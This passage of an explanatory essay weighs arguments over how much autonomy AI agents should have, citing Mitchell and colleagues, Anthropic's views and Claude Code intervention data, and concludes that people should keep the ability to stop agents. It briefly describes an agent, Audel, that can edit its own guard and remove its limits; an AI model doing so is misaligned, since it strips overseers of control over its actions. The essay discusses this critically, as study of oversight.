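Their definition is difficult to apply to current agents. Claude Code and Headlong write and run code all the time, which would put them at the highest level, but a container still limits what that code can do. Audel, which has a whole machine and can edit its own guard, comes closer to what Mitchell and colleagues oppose. Their levels also don't depend on who chose the task. A coding agent fixing a bug on request could rank above an assistant that looks for its own work but has only a few fixed tools. Their argument is therefore stronger against agents that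 can remove their limits than against agents that take the initiative.

Defenders of greater autonomy point to its usefulness. Mitchell and colleagues mention hopes that highly capable systems could compensate for human errors and help with climate change and hunger. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* also acknowledges that autonomy can increase AI's benefits as well as its harms. But, as Mitchell and colleagues essentially reply, a system could be very useful without being able to override people.

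A more practical objection is that human control can waste time without making anyone safer. Anthropic opposes rules that would require a person to approve every action, and it believes current models could handle more autonomy than they exercise. The company sells AI agents, so it benefits if people accept this view. But it still wants people to be able to monitor agents and intervene, so it isn't defending full autonomy as Mitchell and colleagues define it.

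The other main reply is that agents' judgement is improving. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks inside Anthropic doubled, as judged by Claude itself, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. In wider use, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This suggests it can recognise some of its own uncertainty, although Anthropic cautions that it may ask at the wrong moments.

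An agent can get better results without making better decisions about when to act, and in Proactivity-Gym the two were only weakly related. Users may also give an improved agent more to do. If its failure rate fell from 1% to 0.1% while its actions rose from 20 to 200 a day, it would still fail once every five days on average. Mitchell and colleagues add that people are more likely to trust a system wrongly when it is usually right.

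Better judgement is a good reason to let an agent do more types of work without asking, but not to remove people's ability to stop it. If the agent's judgement is as good as its developers hope, people will rarely need to stop it, so keeping this ability will interfere with very little useful work.
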